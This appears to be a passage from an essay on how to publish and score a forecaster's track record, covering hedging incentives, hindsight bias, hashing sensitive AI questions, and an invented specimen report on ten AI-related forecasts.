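A forecaster who knows that newspapers will report her misses might avoid very low probabilities. Suppose she believes that an event has a 5% chance but says 21%, because the report lists every event that happens after she gave it less than 20%. Her expected Brier score rises from 0.048 to 0.073. If she does this on 40 questions, her forecasts will imply that about eight of the events will happen, when only about two will. A full table would expose the hedging, but if the report listed only her misses, hedging would make her record look better.

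Evidence about how forecasters respond is mostly indirect. Concern for their reputations may have made economists reluctant to forecast recessions, but An and colleagues doubted that this was the main reason. The Hurricane Center's experience offers some reassurance. Axios, in *How Hurricane Otis shocked forecasters in a "nightmare scenario"* (2023), called Otis one of the biggest hurricane forecasting failures in years, and the Center then published its own detailed critique. If this scrutiny had made its staff too cautious, they might have stuck to moderate forecasts afterwards.

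Publicity doesn't seem to have made the Center's forecasters reluctant to predict rapid strengthening. From 2023 to 2025, their forecasts caught more cases of it than the models available to them, and did better on a measure that penalises misses and false alarms equally. In 2025 the Center predicted strengthening for Jerry that never came, and NOAA praised its early forecasts of Melissa's rapid strengthening. This doesn't prove that publicity is harmless, since we can't see how the same forecasters would have behaved without it. The Center's forecasters may also have less to lose from a bad forecast than a consultant who depends on clients.

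Hindsight is a more visible problem. Twelve hours before Otis arrived, forecasters predicted a hurricane with winds of 90 mph, but it struck with winds of about 165 mph, according to Norcross in *Shocking Hurricane Otis resonates with forecasters and emergency planners*. Those two numbers make the forecasters look careless. Almost every model also failed, which makes the error easier to understand but doesn't make the forecast any more useful to people in Acapulco. A report can reduce this problem by putting the baseline's forecast beside each miss, along with the reasons the forecaster gave at the time. Explanations written afterwards are much less reliable because forecasters also know the outcome by then.

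Publishing a question that names a specific way to make a weapon, along with a table showing that an AI system succeeded at it, could help someone misuse the system. Most AI questions don't carry this risk. A forecast of whether a company will give a model a "high" risk rating, for example, reveals nothing about how to build anything, so it would be a mistake to keep a whole record secret because of a few dangerous entries.

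For the few sensitive questions, the forecaster could publish a cryptographic hash when each question opens. This is a short code calculated from the text, and it would change if even one word did. An independent reviewer could later read the question, confirm that it matches the hash and check the score. The forecaster should decide which questions are sensitive before she knows the outcomes, and the report should give the average with and without them. Otherwise, she could hide embarrassing forecasts by calling them sensitive.

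### A specimen report

The following report covers ten invented questions. The forecaster published them with their rules on 10 January 2025, and all had a deadline of 31 December. She fixed the baseline probabilities the same day, using past trends and frequencies. The report scores the forecast that stood at noon on 1 February. The thresholds are 20% for misses and 80% for false alarms.

| Nine scored questions | Forecaster | Baseline |
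|---|---|---|
| Mean Brier score | 0.224 | 0.237 |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.45 | 0.10 to 0.37 |
| Mean log score | 0.664 | 0.641 |
| Events expected (four happened) | 3.9 | 3.1 |

| | Event | Forecast | Baseline | Outcome | Brier score | Baseline's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI scores 80% on coding test A | 70% | 50% | Yes | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| 2 | AI scores 60% on mathematics test B | 15% | 30% | Yes (miss) | 0.723 | 0.490 |
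| 3 | AI completes half of a set of day-long software tasks | 40% | 50% | No | 0.160 | 0.250 |
| 4 | Company C lets the public download its best model | 85% | 60% | No (false alarm) | 0.723 | 0.360 |
| 5 | Company D's annualised revenue passes $10 billion | 60% | 40% | Yes (corrected) | 0.160 | 0.360 |
| 6 | Country E requires licences for large AI models | 5% | 10% | No | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| 7 | Conference F accepts a paper written entirely by AI | 30% | 20% | No | 0.090 | 0.040 |
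| 8 | An AI failure costs one company over $100 million | 10% | 10% | No | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 9 | Company G opens a one-gigawatt data centre | 75% | 40% | Yes | 0.063 | 0.360 |
| 10 | Company H rates a model "high" for cyber risk | 35% | 50% | Void | – | – |

The forecaster's mean Brier score was 0.012 better than the baseline's, with a 95% interval from 0.17 better to 0.15 worse. Her log score was slightly worse than the baseline's. The interval treats the questions as independent, but the first three all depend on the pace of AI progress, so the true interval is probably wider. Nine questions are too few to show whether she forecasts better than the baseline.

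Her forecast on Question 2 was a miss. On 1 February she wrote that AI systems still made too many errors in long proofs. A model released in September scored 63%. She had raised her forecast to 45% by August, but only the February forecast counts. The outcome favours the baseline by 2 to 1, which is weak evidence on its own.

Question 4 was a false alarm. She relied on a public promise by the company, which postponed the release in November because of security concerns. The outcome favours the baseline by about 2.7 to 1. She now gives less weight to announcements that don't include a date.

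The report first recorded Question 5 as "no" because a reviewer had used the company's total revenue for the year. A reader objected on 12 January 2026, and a second reviewer with no stake in the result changed it to "yes" on 20 January. The correction improved the forecaster's mean from 0.247 to 0.224 and worsened the baseline's from 0.214 to 0.237.

Question 10 was voided because the company replaced its rating system in June, and the rules didn't cover that possibility. The forecaster's mean over ten questions would have been 0.244 if the question had resolved "yes" and 0.214 if it had resolved "no". The baseline's mean would have been 0.238 either way.

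Either the correction or the voided question could determine which of the two has the better Brier score, and readers could not tell this from the averages. For a record of several hundred questions, the report could put the full table in a downloadable file and keep the summary and notes on the page.
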